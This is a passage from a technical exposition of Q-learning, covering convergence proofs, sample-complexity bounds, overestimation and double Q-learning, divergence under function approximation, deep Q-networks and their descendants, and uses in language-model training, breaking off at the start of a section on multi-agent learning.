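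The classical theory did not quite fit Q-learning, though. Its proofs typically follow a smooth measure of distance, such as the sum of squared errors, and show that it shrinks on average, but H is only certain to shrink the largest error. For example, suppose two tables for the two-state world differ by 1 in the entry for staying in B, the best action there, and agree everywhere else. After applying H, they differ by 0.9 in two entries, because both "go" in A and "stay" in B lead to B. The largest difference falls from 1 to 0.9, but the sum of squared differences rises from 1 to 1.62.

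Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, solved this by tracking the largest error. He first proved that the table stays bounded, so from some time on every entry is within some distance D of its correct value. Because H is a contraction, the average target for every entry is then within γD of the correct value. As the agent keeps updating an entry, the infinite sum of learning rates makes the old value fade, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. Eventually every entry is within a little more than γD of Q* and stays there. The argument then repeats with this smaller distance in place of D. If the margin above γD is small enough, the distance shrinks by a fixed factor each round and goes to zero.

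This argument doesn't depend on the order of the updates. The agent may update one entry a thousand times as often as another, as long as it never stops updating either and the learning rates at those updates meet the conditions. An entry that is updated rarely delays the next round but doesn't undo the progress already made.

### What the later proofs added

The card-game proof works only for Q-learning. Jaakkola and colleagues proved a more general theorem about noisy updates whose average effect is a contraction. It covers both Q-learning and TD(λ), a family of temporal-difference methods that blend predictions made from one step of real rewards, two steps, three steps and so on. They also dropped the assumption that rewards are bounded, requiring only that their variance be finite.

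Tsitsiklis allowed the same kind of unbounded rewards and also removed a restriction that matters more in practice. He reads the 1992 proof as implicitly treating the learning rates as fixed in advance, with a rate of zero for every pair that the agent does not try at a given step. But an epsilon-greedy agent chooses what to try based on what it has learned, so which rates are zero cannot be fixed in advance. His proof lets these choices depend on everything that has happened so far, though not on the outcome the agent is about to see. It also covers parallel computers whose processors update different entries and sometimes use old copies of each other's results.

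Tsitsiklis also extended the result to more problems without discounting, including ones that might never end. For example, a driver looking for the cheapest route through a road network could go round in circles for ever. He proved that Q-learning still converges if some policy is sure to reach the destination, every policy that might not reach it has infinite expected cost from some starting point, and the estimates stay bounded. He showed that the estimates stay bounded if neither the costs nor the starting estimates are negative.

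Borkar and Meyn used a different tool, an ordinary differential equation (ODE). When the learning rates are small, the table changes little from one update to the next and the noise largely cancels. If the agent updates all entries together, the table then closely follows the smooth path given by

dQ/dt = HQ − Q

Every solution of this equation approaches Q*, because H is a contraction. Earlier proofs of this kind usually assumed that the table's entries stay bounded. Borkar and Meyn proved that they do by considering very large entries. The rewards are then negligible by comparison, and the rest of the equation pulls the entries back towards zero.

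Their method also shows that if the learning rate α is constant and small enough, the expected squared error ends up no larger than a constant times α. They also gave the first proof that Q-learning converges for agents that update one entry at a time and minimize their average cost per step instead of a discounted sum. But their result for such updates requires the agent to update all entries comparably often, which Tsitsiklis does not need for discounted problems. None of these theorems gives the number of steps an agent needs to get close to Q*.

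### Learning rates without visit counters

The easiest way to meet the conditions on the learning rates is to count the visits to each state-action pair and use a rate such as 1/(i + 1) on the ith visit. In practice, most people let the rate depend only on the total number of steps t. Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, call the visit count a local clock and the total number of steps a global clock.

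When the learning rate follows a global clock, trying every pair infinitely often no longer guarantees convergence. Suppose the rate at step t is 1/(t + 1) and the agent tries some pair only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The rates at those steps are 1/2, 1/5, 1/10, 1/17, …, which have a finite sum, so the pair's entry may stop short of its correct value. The problem goes away if the agent keeps giving each pair a steady share of its steps.

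Antrobius and Zhang cite three proofs, published between 2020 and 2025, that Q-learning with discounting also converges with a global clock. They know of no method for discounted problems that converges with one kind of clock and diverges with the other, but they found one for average rewards, called differential temporal-difference learning. Unlike Q-learning, this method evaluates a fixed policy. It estimates both the average reward per step and the values of the states, and a parameter η sets how fast the estimate of the average changes compared with the values.

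With a local clock, this method converges for every positive η. Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, set out to remove the need for the local clock. They note that a state first visited at step 100 gets the first learning rate in the schedule with a local clock, but the hundredth with a global one. They proved that the method also converges with a global clock when η is small enough.

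Antrobius and Zhang then built a problem with 25 states in which the ODE for the global clock is unstable when η is between 1/550 and 3/550, and stable outside that range. The values diverged in their runs with η = 2/550, but they did not prove that the algorithm itself diverges with probability 1. A global clock makes the values of rarely visited states change more slowly, but their analysis shows that in discounted policy evaluation no such difference in speed can make the ODE unstable.

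*Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) describes scaling the learning rates by visit counts as essential for average-reward Q-learning to converge to the correct values.

### A computer-checked proof

Convergence proofs in this field have contained errors. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, gives several examples, including a published paper whose correction withdrew a main result and a textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. He therefore wrote a proof for Q-learning in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Others had used the proof checkers Coq and Isabelle to verify value iteration and a general theorem on stochastic approximation, but none had verified the convergence of Q-learning.

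Zhang's theorem covers an agent that follows a fixed policy in a finite, discounted MDP. The policy must be able to get from any state-action pair to any other, and it must not visit them in a strict cycle. The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, and does not depend on how often each pair has been visited. Under these conditions the Q-table converges to Q* with probability 1. Zhang also verified a version with independent samples, for which any learning rates that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions are sufficient.

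The Lean library had too little material on differential equations for the ODE method, so Zhang used a theorem that Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. It applies to a nonnegative quantity that shrinks on average at each step, apart from small disturbances. The largest error in the table is not smooth enough for this, so he replaced it with the p-norm with a large p, a smooth measure of distance that approximates it.

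An agent's consecutive steps are not independent, since each one starts where the last one ended. Zhang deals with this by grouping the steps into longer and longer blocks. The lower limit of 2/3 on ν comes from this technique, not from Q-learning itself. He cites a proof on paper for ν = 1 and points to ODE methods for smaller values, including some at or below 1/2, where the squares of the learning rates no longer have a finite sum. Many proof steps that human readers accept at a glance can be long in Lean. One formula for an expected value in a Markov chain took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the whole project.

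Because the policy is fixed, the theorem applies to an agent that always explores at random, but not to an epsilon-greedy agent, whose behaviour changes with its table. Tsitsiklis's 1994 pen-and-paper proof covers epsilon-greedy agents, provided that they keep trying every action in every state and their learning rates meet the conditions. Zhang expects that verifying the epsilon-greedy case for learning rates without visit counters will require major changes to his framework, because the agent's estimates affect which states it visits.

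## How much experience does Q-learning need?

The convergence proofs guarantee that Q-learning eventually approaches Q*, but they put no limit on how long this takes. Researchers therefore study sample complexity, the number of samples (s, a, r, s') an agent needs before, with high probability, every entry in its table is within a chosen error ε of Q*. This ε is unrelated to the exploration rate, also written ε.

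The results below assume rewards between 0 and 1, so Q-values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). This number is called the effective horizon because rewards much further away than that many steps hardly count. It is 100 when γ = 0.99. Much of the theory also assumes a simulator that returns one sample for every state-action pair in each round, so the agent can update its whole table at once and does not have to explore.

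### Learning rates

Q-learning can be slow even in a world with one state, one action and no rewards, where the correct Q-value is 0. Suppose the table starts at 1, γ is 0.99 and the learning rate is 1/n on the nth update. Each target is 0.99 times the current entry, so the nth update multiplies the entry by 1 − 0.01/n. After a million updates the entry is still 0.87, and reaching 0.5 takes about 10³⁰ updates. Progress is this slow because the learning rate gives early targets, which are based on a wrong starting guess, as much weight as recent ones.

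*The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvári, 1997) proved a general bound on Q-learning's error. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the error after t steps is at most of order 1/t^(R(1 − γ)), where R is how often the agent samples the rarest state-action pair divided by how often it samples the most common one. Even with R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the exponent is only 0.01.

In 2003 Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour showed that the number of samples Q-learning needs can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ) when the learning rate is 1/n. With rates that shrink more slowly, such as 1/n^0.8, the number grows only polynomially.

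Another solution is to adjust the rate to the horizon. Wainwright (2019), in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, proved that the rate 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) also gives a polynomial bound. In the one-state world, this rate leaves an error of exactly 1/(1 + 0.01n), which is about 1% after 10,000 updates.

A recent proposal decreases the learning rate linearly to zero over a run of planned length. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) tested it on a 4-by-4 grid with γ = 0.99 and 20,000 episodes. Agents with this rate did about as well early in the run as agents with a constant rate, but unlike those agents, they also converged.

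### The cost of a long horizon

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how the cost of Q-learning depends on the horizon. Write |S| and |A| for the numbers of states and actions. They proved that Q-learning with a simulator needs on the order of

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the learning rate is either a suitable constant or adjusted to the horizon. The best earlier bounds had a fifth power of 1 − γ. They also proved that the fourth power cannot be improved for these learning rates.

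In the worst case, an agent that estimates P from its samples and then plans with the estimate needs on the order of |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples, and no method can improve on that order. Q-learning needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples, which is 100 times as many at γ = 0.99.

The table compares the bounds per state-action pair for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible Q-value. The numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing the bounds but not for predicting how long a run will take.

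| Method | Order of samples per pair | At γ = 0.99, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, rate 1/n | 2^(1/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | 10³⁸ |
| Q-learning, rate 1/n^0.8 | 1 / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε^2.5) | 10¹⁰ |
| Q-learning, rate adjusted to the horizon | 1 / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | 10⁸ |
| Best possible | 1 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | 10⁶ |

Li and colleagues proved their upper bound in this form for ε up to 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) extends it to every ε up to 1/(1 − γ) with a simpler proof.

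The constant learning rate in this result has to be of order (1 − γ)³ε², which is about one in a million in the example above. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) averages a batch of samples for each update, so the learning rate does not have to shrink with ε, but the bound again depends on the fifth power of 1 − γ.

For agents that maximise average reward per step, *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) gives a sample bound of order |S||A|D³/ε³ for plain Q-learning. Here D measures how much the starting state can change the total reward under optimal play. The paper attributes the gap between this bound and the best possible one to Q-learning's inefficiency in discounted problems.

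### Overestimation

If every state has only one action, Q-learning is the same as temporal-difference learning, and Li and colleagues proved that it then needs as few samples as possible. The max in the target is therefore the reason Q-learning needs more samples than necessary when states have several actions.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 1 unless both are too low, so its average is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.5. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages 0.998. Q-learning uses the largest estimate in its targets, so the overestimate spreads to the entries for earlier states.

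Li and colleagues built a world with four states in which this does as much damage as their upper bound allows:

- State 0 gives no reward, and the agent can never leave it.
- State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and has two identical actions. Either one keeps the agent in State 1 with probability p and otherwise sends it to State 0.
- State 2 works like State 1 but has only one action.
- State 3 gives a reward of 1 per step forever. It is there to simplify the proof.

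They set p = (4γ − 1)/(3γ). At γ = 0.99, p is about 0.9966, and States 1 and 2 are each worth 75.

The two actions in State 1 are identical, so the agent cannot make a bad choice there. But the table has a separate entry for each action, with separate noise, and the target uses the larger entry. If the larger entry is on average δ above the mean m of the two, then m settles where m = 1 + γp(m + δ), which gives m = 75 + 74δ. The bias grows 74-fold because the agent mostly stays in State 1, so each overestimate goes into the next target for the same state.

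A rough calculation gives the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). For the starting guess to fade within n updates, the learning rate α has to be of order 1/((1 − γ)n). The rare moves to State 0 give the targets a variance of order 1/(1 − γ). The difference between the two entries, and therefore δ, is then of order √(α/(1 − γ)), or 1/((1 − γ)√n). The feedback multiplies δ by 1/(1 − γ), so the error is of order 1/((1 − γ)²√n). It falls to ε only when n is of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

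Errors also feed back in State 2, but they can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. The remaining error is of order 1/((1 − γ)^1.5 √n), so the n needed for a given accuracy grows as the third power of 1/(1 − γ).

Underestimation is a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues compare Q-learning with a learner that starts from the same table and sees the same samples, but whose target always uses the value of an optimal policy's next action instead of the maximum value. This learner's entries are never higher than Q-learning's. Since it does temporal-difference learning, its error follows the third-power bound, so Q-learning's entries cannot be much too low.

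### Double Q-learning and variance reduction

Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010 to remove the upward bias. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and tosses a coin after each step to decide which one to update. If it updates Q₁, it finds the action b* with the largest entry Q₁(s', b*), but takes that action's value from the other table:

Q₁(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s', b*) ]

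If it updates Q₂, the tables swap roles. If lucky samples make an action look too good in Q₁, its samples in Q₂ are unlikely to have been just as lucky. In the example with two worthless actions, choosing with one set of estimates and evaluating with an independent set gives the correct average of 0.

Double estimation can underestimate the maximum when the actions differ in value. Suppose the first action is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0, with the same errors of plus or minus 1. The larger of the two estimates averages 0.875, above the correct maximum of 0.5. Double estimation picks the wrong action a quarter of the time, so it averages 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375.

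Van Hasselt and others later adapted double Q-learning to neural networks. It is not clear that double Q-learning needs fewer samples than plain Q-learning in the worst case. Li and colleagues note that it has been proved to converge in a finite number of samples, but not to improve on the original.

Variance-reduced Q-learning, which Wainwright introduced in 2019, does provably beat it. The agent works in rounds. At the start of each round, it freezes a copy Q̄ of its table and uses a large batch of samples to compute M(s, a), an accurate estimate of the average of max_b Q̄(s', b) after taking a in s. During the round, its target is

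r + γ [ max_b Q(s', b) − max_b Q̄(s', b) ] + γ M(s, a)

This target is much less noisy than the ordinary one, and it would have the same average if M were exact. At γ = 0.99, max_b Q(s', b) can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, depending on the next state. If Q and Q̄ are both within 1 of Q*, the difference in brackets is at most 2 in size, and the noise shrinks further as the tables improve.

When the allowed error ε is at most 1, the method needs the fewest samples possible, up to logarithmic factors. According to Chen and colleagues, no known model-free method achieves this when ε is much larger than 1, so a model-based planner still has the advantage when data are scarce and a rough answer is enough.

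### The cost of exploration

Without a simulator, the agent gets samples only for the pairs it visits. Li and colleagues also studied an agent that follows one fixed policy. Their bound replaces |S||A| with 1/μ, where μ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited pair. If the agent tries that pair only once in a million steps, 1/μ is a million, even in a small world. The bound also includes extra steps at the start, and their number depends on how quickly the agent's starting point stops affecting its path.

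Jin and colleagues (2018) asked in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* whether Q-learning can be efficient when the agent has to collect its own data. They pointed out that Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration can need exponentially many episodes. Their version adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

They study episodes of L steps without discounting, so the agent keeps a separate table Q_h for each step h. Every entry starts at L, the highest possible value. The agent always takes the action with the largest entry, and on the nth visit to a pair at step h it updates

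Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − αₙ) Q_h(s, a) + αₙ [ r + V_{h+1}(s') + bₙ ]

where V_{h+1}(s') is the largest entry for s' at the next step, capped at L. The bonus bₙ is a constant times √(L³ι/n), where ι is a logarithmic factor. Four times as many visits halve the bonus. Simply starting with high values has a similar effect at first, but the bonus also protects the agent from giving up on a good action after a few unlucky samples.

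The measure of success here is regret, the total reward the agent loses over K episodes by not playing optimally from the start:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V*(s₁ᵏ) − V^πₖ(s₁ᵏ) ]

where s₁ᵏ is the first state of episode k and πₖ is the agent's policy in that episode. Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret is at most of order √(L⁵|S||A|K), up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√K.

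The proof shows that, with high probability, the bonuses are large enough to keep every entry at or above its true value. The loss in an episode is then at most the amount by which the agent's estimate exceeds what its policy earns. This excess comes from the bonuses and from excess in the estimates for the next step. Over N visits to a pair, the bonuses sum to order √N, because 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. Adding over all pairs gives the factor √(|S||A|K).

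The excess must also not grow too much as it passes back through the L steps of an episode. The learning rate αₙ = (L + 1)/(L + n) ensures this by keeping the total weight of any one error in all later estimates for its pair at or below 1 + 1/L. Over L steps, the excess therefore grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which is below 2.72. With a rate of 1/n, an error from visit i would have weight 1/N after every later visit N. The sum of these weights keeps growing with the number of visits, and that growth could multiply at each of the L steps.

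No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(L³|S||A|K) once K is large enough. A more elaborate bonus, based on how much the next state's value varies, brings Q-learning to within a factor of √L of this limit for large K.

A regret bound also gives a way to find one good policy. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai et al., 2019) does this by choosing at random among the policies the agent used in its K episodes. With the simpler kind of bonus, the chosen policy is, with high probability, within ε of optimal after on the order of L⁵|S||A|/ε² episodes.

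*Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted the bonus to discounted problems that never restart. Its bound is of order |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁷ ε²). The dependence on ε and on the numbers of states and actions is the best possible, but the seventh power makes the bound very large for long horizons.

In episodic problems, adding variance reduction to the bonuses removes the remaining factor of √L, but only after a long start-up phase. Planning methods that estimate P achieve the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of episodes. They may need to store up to |S|²|A| transition probabilities, while Q-learning stores only |S||A| values for each step of the episode. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any model-free method can match planning methods at every sample size while using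 less memory.

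## Which methods grew from Q-learning, and what happens without a table?

The 1992 theorem covers an agent that keeps a separate entry for each pair of state and action. Watkins and Dayan warned in the same paper that Q-learning "may not converge correctly for other representations", as Watkins had shown in his thesis. Most large problems need another representation. In the video game Tetris, the wall of bricks has 200 squares, each full or empty. A table would need up to 2²⁰⁰ rows for the wall alone, and the agent would almost never see the same arrangement of bricks twice.

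The usual solution is function approximation, which stores the Q-values in a formula with adjustable weights w. The formula may be a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the wall, or it may be a neural network. After each step the agent changes the weights:

w ← w + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s', b; w) − Q(s, a; w) ] ∇Q(s, a; w)

Here ∇Q(s, a; w) lists how fast Q(s, a; w) changes with each weight. In a table, each entry is a separate weight, so the rule reduces to ordinary Q-learning. With other formulas, an update for one state also changes the values of other states. This lets the agent make sensible choices in states it has never visited, but it can also make learning diverge.

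### Two states and one weight

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a standard example. State 1 always leads to State 2, and State 2 always leads to itself. There is only one action and every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0. The agent uses a single weight w to estimate the value of State 1 as w and State 2 as 2w, so w = 0 would give exactly the right values.

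Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, and the agent updates only State 1. The target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so w rises from 1 to 1.098. But this also increases the estimate for State 2 from 2 to 2.196, which raises the next target. Every update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 11,500. With any γ above 1/2, w keeps growing in the same way.

The update resembles gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. But the target also depends on w, and Q-learning treats it as a constant. The true gradient of the squared error at State 1 includes this dependence, and following it would shrink w by about 10% per update. In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed methods that follow the true gradient. When transitions are random, however, these methods need two independent samples of the next state to get the gradient right on average, and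 an agent normally sees only one.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used the example to show that approximation can also undo the contraction that the convergence proofs rely on. They combined value iteration with a least-squares fit, which picks the weight with the smallest sum of squared errors. With w = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2, and the largest error is 2. A sweep of value iteration changes both estimates to 1.98, so the largest error falls slightly. The agent cannot store 1.98 for both states, because the estimate for State 2 has to be twice the estimate for State 1. The best fit is w = 1.188, which gives estimates of 1.188 and 2.376 and raises the largest error above 2. Each round multiplies w by 1.2γ, so w grows without limit whenever γ is above 5/6.

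Some approximations still guarantee convergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that value iteration converges if the agent divides the states into groups and keeps one entry per group, and they noted that the proof extends to Q-learning. It converges because each entry is an average of targets, and averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two sets of numbers. But if the optimal values within a group differ by up to e, the error in the result can be as large as e/(1 − γ), which is 100e at γ = 0.99.

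### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the dangerous combination the "deadly triad". It consists of function approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping, which means using one estimate as part of the target for another. In the two-state example, w stops growing if any one of them is missing:

- With a table, updates to State 1 leave State 2 unchanged, so the target stays at 1.98.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is the total reward that the agent actually receives, which is 0.
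- With on-policy data, the agent passes through State 1 once and then stays in State 2. Each update there multiplies w by 0.996, so 24 of them are enough to cancel one update at State 1.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that temporal-difference learning with a weighted sum of features converges if the agent samples states as often as the process visits them. On-policy data meets this condition, but Q-learning is off-policy and in general does not.

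### Deep Q-networks

Neural networks had one early success in this field, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon. It combined a network with temporal-difference learning and reached the level of the best human players in the early 1990s. Similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers went less well. These weaker results and the known examples of divergence led most researchers to concentrate on weighted sums of features.

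In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues returned to neural networks. Their deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and the score. It took the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output one Q-value for each of the 4 to 18 possible actions. The agent explored epsilon-greedily, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, and trained for 10 million frames per game. To use the same learning rate for every game, the team set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one.

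The agent learned by experience replay, a technique that Long-Ji Lin had introduced in 1992. It stored its steps (s, a, r, s') in a memory that held the most recent million frames, and after each new step it updated the network on 32 stored steps chosen at random. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for this:

- The agent can use each step in many updates.
- Consecutive frames are very similar, so learning from them in order is inefficient.
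- The agent's current policy determines what it sees next. If moving left looks best, most new samples come from the left side of the screen, and this feedback can lead to oscillation or divergence. Mixing in older experience reduces the effect.

The stored steps come from older policies, so the learning rule has to be off-policy, which is why they chose Q-learning.

Replay would also have helped the agent in the earlier world with states A and B. After step 4, it could have replayed its first trip to B, which would have raised Q(A, go) to 0.8775 without a second trip.

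In the limiting case, the card deck of Watkins and Dayan is reused endlessly and gives the optimal values for the recorded sample of the world. DQN does not reach this limit because new steps keep replacing old ones in its memory.

A second version, published in *Nature* in 2015, added a target network, a frozen copy of the network that the agent uses to compute the targets. The agent refreshes the copy every 10,000 updates, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes. This slows the divergence in the example with one weight but does not stop it. There, w would approach 1.98, stay there until the next refresh, and then approach 3.92.

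The 2013 version beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 version played 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, its performance fell severely without replay.

DQN worked even though it combines all three parts of the deadly triad. To investigate why, Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of it with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100. With ordinary Q-learning targets, the estimates went above 100 in 61% of the runs. They often rose past a million, but typically came back below 100 and never grew without limit. The most stable variants used a target network, either in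 the ordinary way or as the second estimator in double Q-learning. Including several steps of real rewards in the targets also helped.

Larger networks were less stable, although Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to be more stable because they can store values more independently, as a table does. In the two-state example, however, a more flexible formula helped. When they added a second weight u and estimated the values as w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the estimates first grew and then converged to 0. DQN's estimates may recover in a similar way, but neither the example nor the Atari runs proves that they always will.

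### The family

Many later methods change one part of Q-learning or DQN. The oldest variant, Q(λ), is in Watkins's thesis. Its targets blend predictions as in TD(λ), so a reward affects the estimates for earlier states and actions sooner. The 1992 proof did not cover Q(λ), and Rémi Munos and colleagues proved its convergence only in 2016.

Several methods improve how DQN learns from its data. Prioritised replay samples the steps with the largest temporal-difference errors more often, and in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) it beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. A dueling network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, then adds the two, so it can learn that a state is bad without trying every action there. Distributional methods learn the whole probability distribution of the discounted sum of rewards instead of only its average.

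Soft Q-learning gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. It replaces the max in the target with a smooth version,

T log Σ_b e^(Q(s', b)/T)

where T is the temperature, and its optimal policy is Boltzmann exploration at that temperature. If the two entries for s' are 18 and 17.2, the formula gives 18.37 at T = 1 and almost exactly 18 at T = 0.1. Soft actor-critic trains a second network to choose actions in roughly this way. It therefore also works when the actions are continuous, as with the forces on a robot's joints, where an agent cannot list every action to find the best one.

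Other methods learn from a fixed dataset, such as records of past medical treatments. In ordinary Q-learning, the network may overestimate the value of an action that the dataset does not contain. The max may then select that action, and the agent cannot try it to correct the estimate. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value of a state from the better actions that the dataset contains there, so its targets never use an action outside the data. For teams, value decomposition builds a joint Q-value from a separate part for each agent.

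### New results on stability

Many researchers long believed that Q-learning in its original form could diverge when it estimated values with a weighted sum of features. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the weights stay bounded if the agent explores in a particular way. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a bound on how quickly the weights reach a bounded region. Their result requires no target network, replay or other modification of the update.

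The agent in their theorem acts uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule. Once the weights are large, its temperature is proportional to their size, so doubling all the weights does not change its behaviour. The theorem requires ε and the constant of proportionality to be small, which keeps the agent close to greedy, so the data come from nearly the same policy that the max evaluates. The result therefore does not contradict the two-state example, in which the agent updated State 1 repeatedly regardless of where the process went.

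Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a seven-state counterexample by Baird, with γ = 0.99 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. The weights stayed bounded over 1,500 steps in ten runs, but bounded weights may keep changing and may give poor Q-values. Gordon had already proved a similar result for Sarsa in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), showing that its weights may oscillate but cannot diverge. Even when the features can represent Q* exactly, finding an optimal policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

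For neural networks, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that temporal-difference learning can converge without a target network or replay, even with off-policy data, if the network includes regularisation such as LayerNorm. LayerNorm rescales the numbers inside a network layer so that their mean and spread stay fixed. Their algorithm, PQN, runs many copies of the game at once, so each update already draws on varied situations. As *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains, PQN also uses a multi-step target:

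G = r + γ [ λG' + (1 − λ) max_b Q(s', b) ]

where G' is the same quantity one step later. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary Q-learning target, and with λ = 1 it is the full discounted reward until the end of the episode.

### Long horizons

Stable learning can still give poor results when a task takes many steps. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park argued that errors in Q-learning's targets build up because each target contains an estimate learned from another estimate, and so on to the end of the task. One source of these errors is the overestimation that slows tabular Q-learning. In a table, enough samples eventually remove it, but Park doubts that more data and larger networks can do the same for current deep methods when a task needs more than about a hundred meaningful decisions.

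*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports the experiments behind this argument. Park and colleagues trained standard methods for learning from fixed datasets on up to a billion steps of simulated data, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included moving cubes, solving puzzles and steering a humanoid through a maze, and some took more than 1,000 steps. The data covered what the agents needed to know, and the agents saw the exact state, so poor exploration or blurry images could not explain a failure. Even with larger networks and longer training, none of the methods solved all the tasks, and their performance often levelled off far below the best possible.

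Shortening the horizon helped. One way to do this is to put n real rewards into each target before using an estimate. With n = 10, a task of 1,000 steps has a chain of about 100 estimates instead of 1,000. Methods that divide a task into subgoals worked even better. But Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, points out that these techniques reduce the problem only by a constant factor. Park instead proposes finding the value of a long route by combining the values of two shorter ones. Halving the route repeatedly reduces the chain for 1,000 steps to about ten estimates.

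### Language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training large language models, but most of it does not use Q-learning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that policy-gradient and actor-critic methods dominate. A policy-gradient method directly changes the model's weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. GRPO, a widely used example, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

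*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to vocabulary size, on the grounds that finding the largest Q-value among up to 128,000 tokens at every position is intractable. This is unconvincing, because a language model already computes a score for every token each time it writes one, and finding the largest takes little compute. A better reason is that those scores represent probabilities, not Q-values, so a Q-learning method needs either a new model, which takes a lot of compute, or a way to reinterpret the old one. Park adds that fresh answers from a language model are easy to generate, so reusing old data matters less than it does in robotics.

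*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the change in the logarithm of a token's probability since the previous version of the language model, multiplied by a constant, as a Q-value. The method learns the values of a policy that picks every token at random, so its target averages over the possible next tokens, as in Expected Sarsa.

This works because the text only gets longer, so the possible answers form a tree, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A token has a positive value under random play exactly when some continuation leads to a correct answer. An agent with accurate values that always picks the highest-valued token will therefore reach a correct answer if one exists. The survey of 2026 reports that value-based methods of this general kind can need fewer samples and train more stably than policy gradients,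 but they remain a minority.

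## What breaks when several agents learn at once?

The 1992 theorem assumes that the average reward R(s, a) and the transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) stay the same while the agent learns. When several agents share a world, one agent's rewards and next states also depend on what the others do. If the others are learning, their behaviour keeps changing, so there is no fixed Q* for the agent's table to approach. Good play may also require an agent to act at random, whereas a greedy Q-learning agent always picks the action with the largest entry.

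### A moving target

Suppose agent i in a Markov game keeps a table for its own actions only. From its point of view, the probability of reaching s' after taking action a_i in state s is

P_i(s' | s, a_i) = Σ_a₋ᵢ P(s' | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ) Π_{j≠i} π_j(a_j | s)

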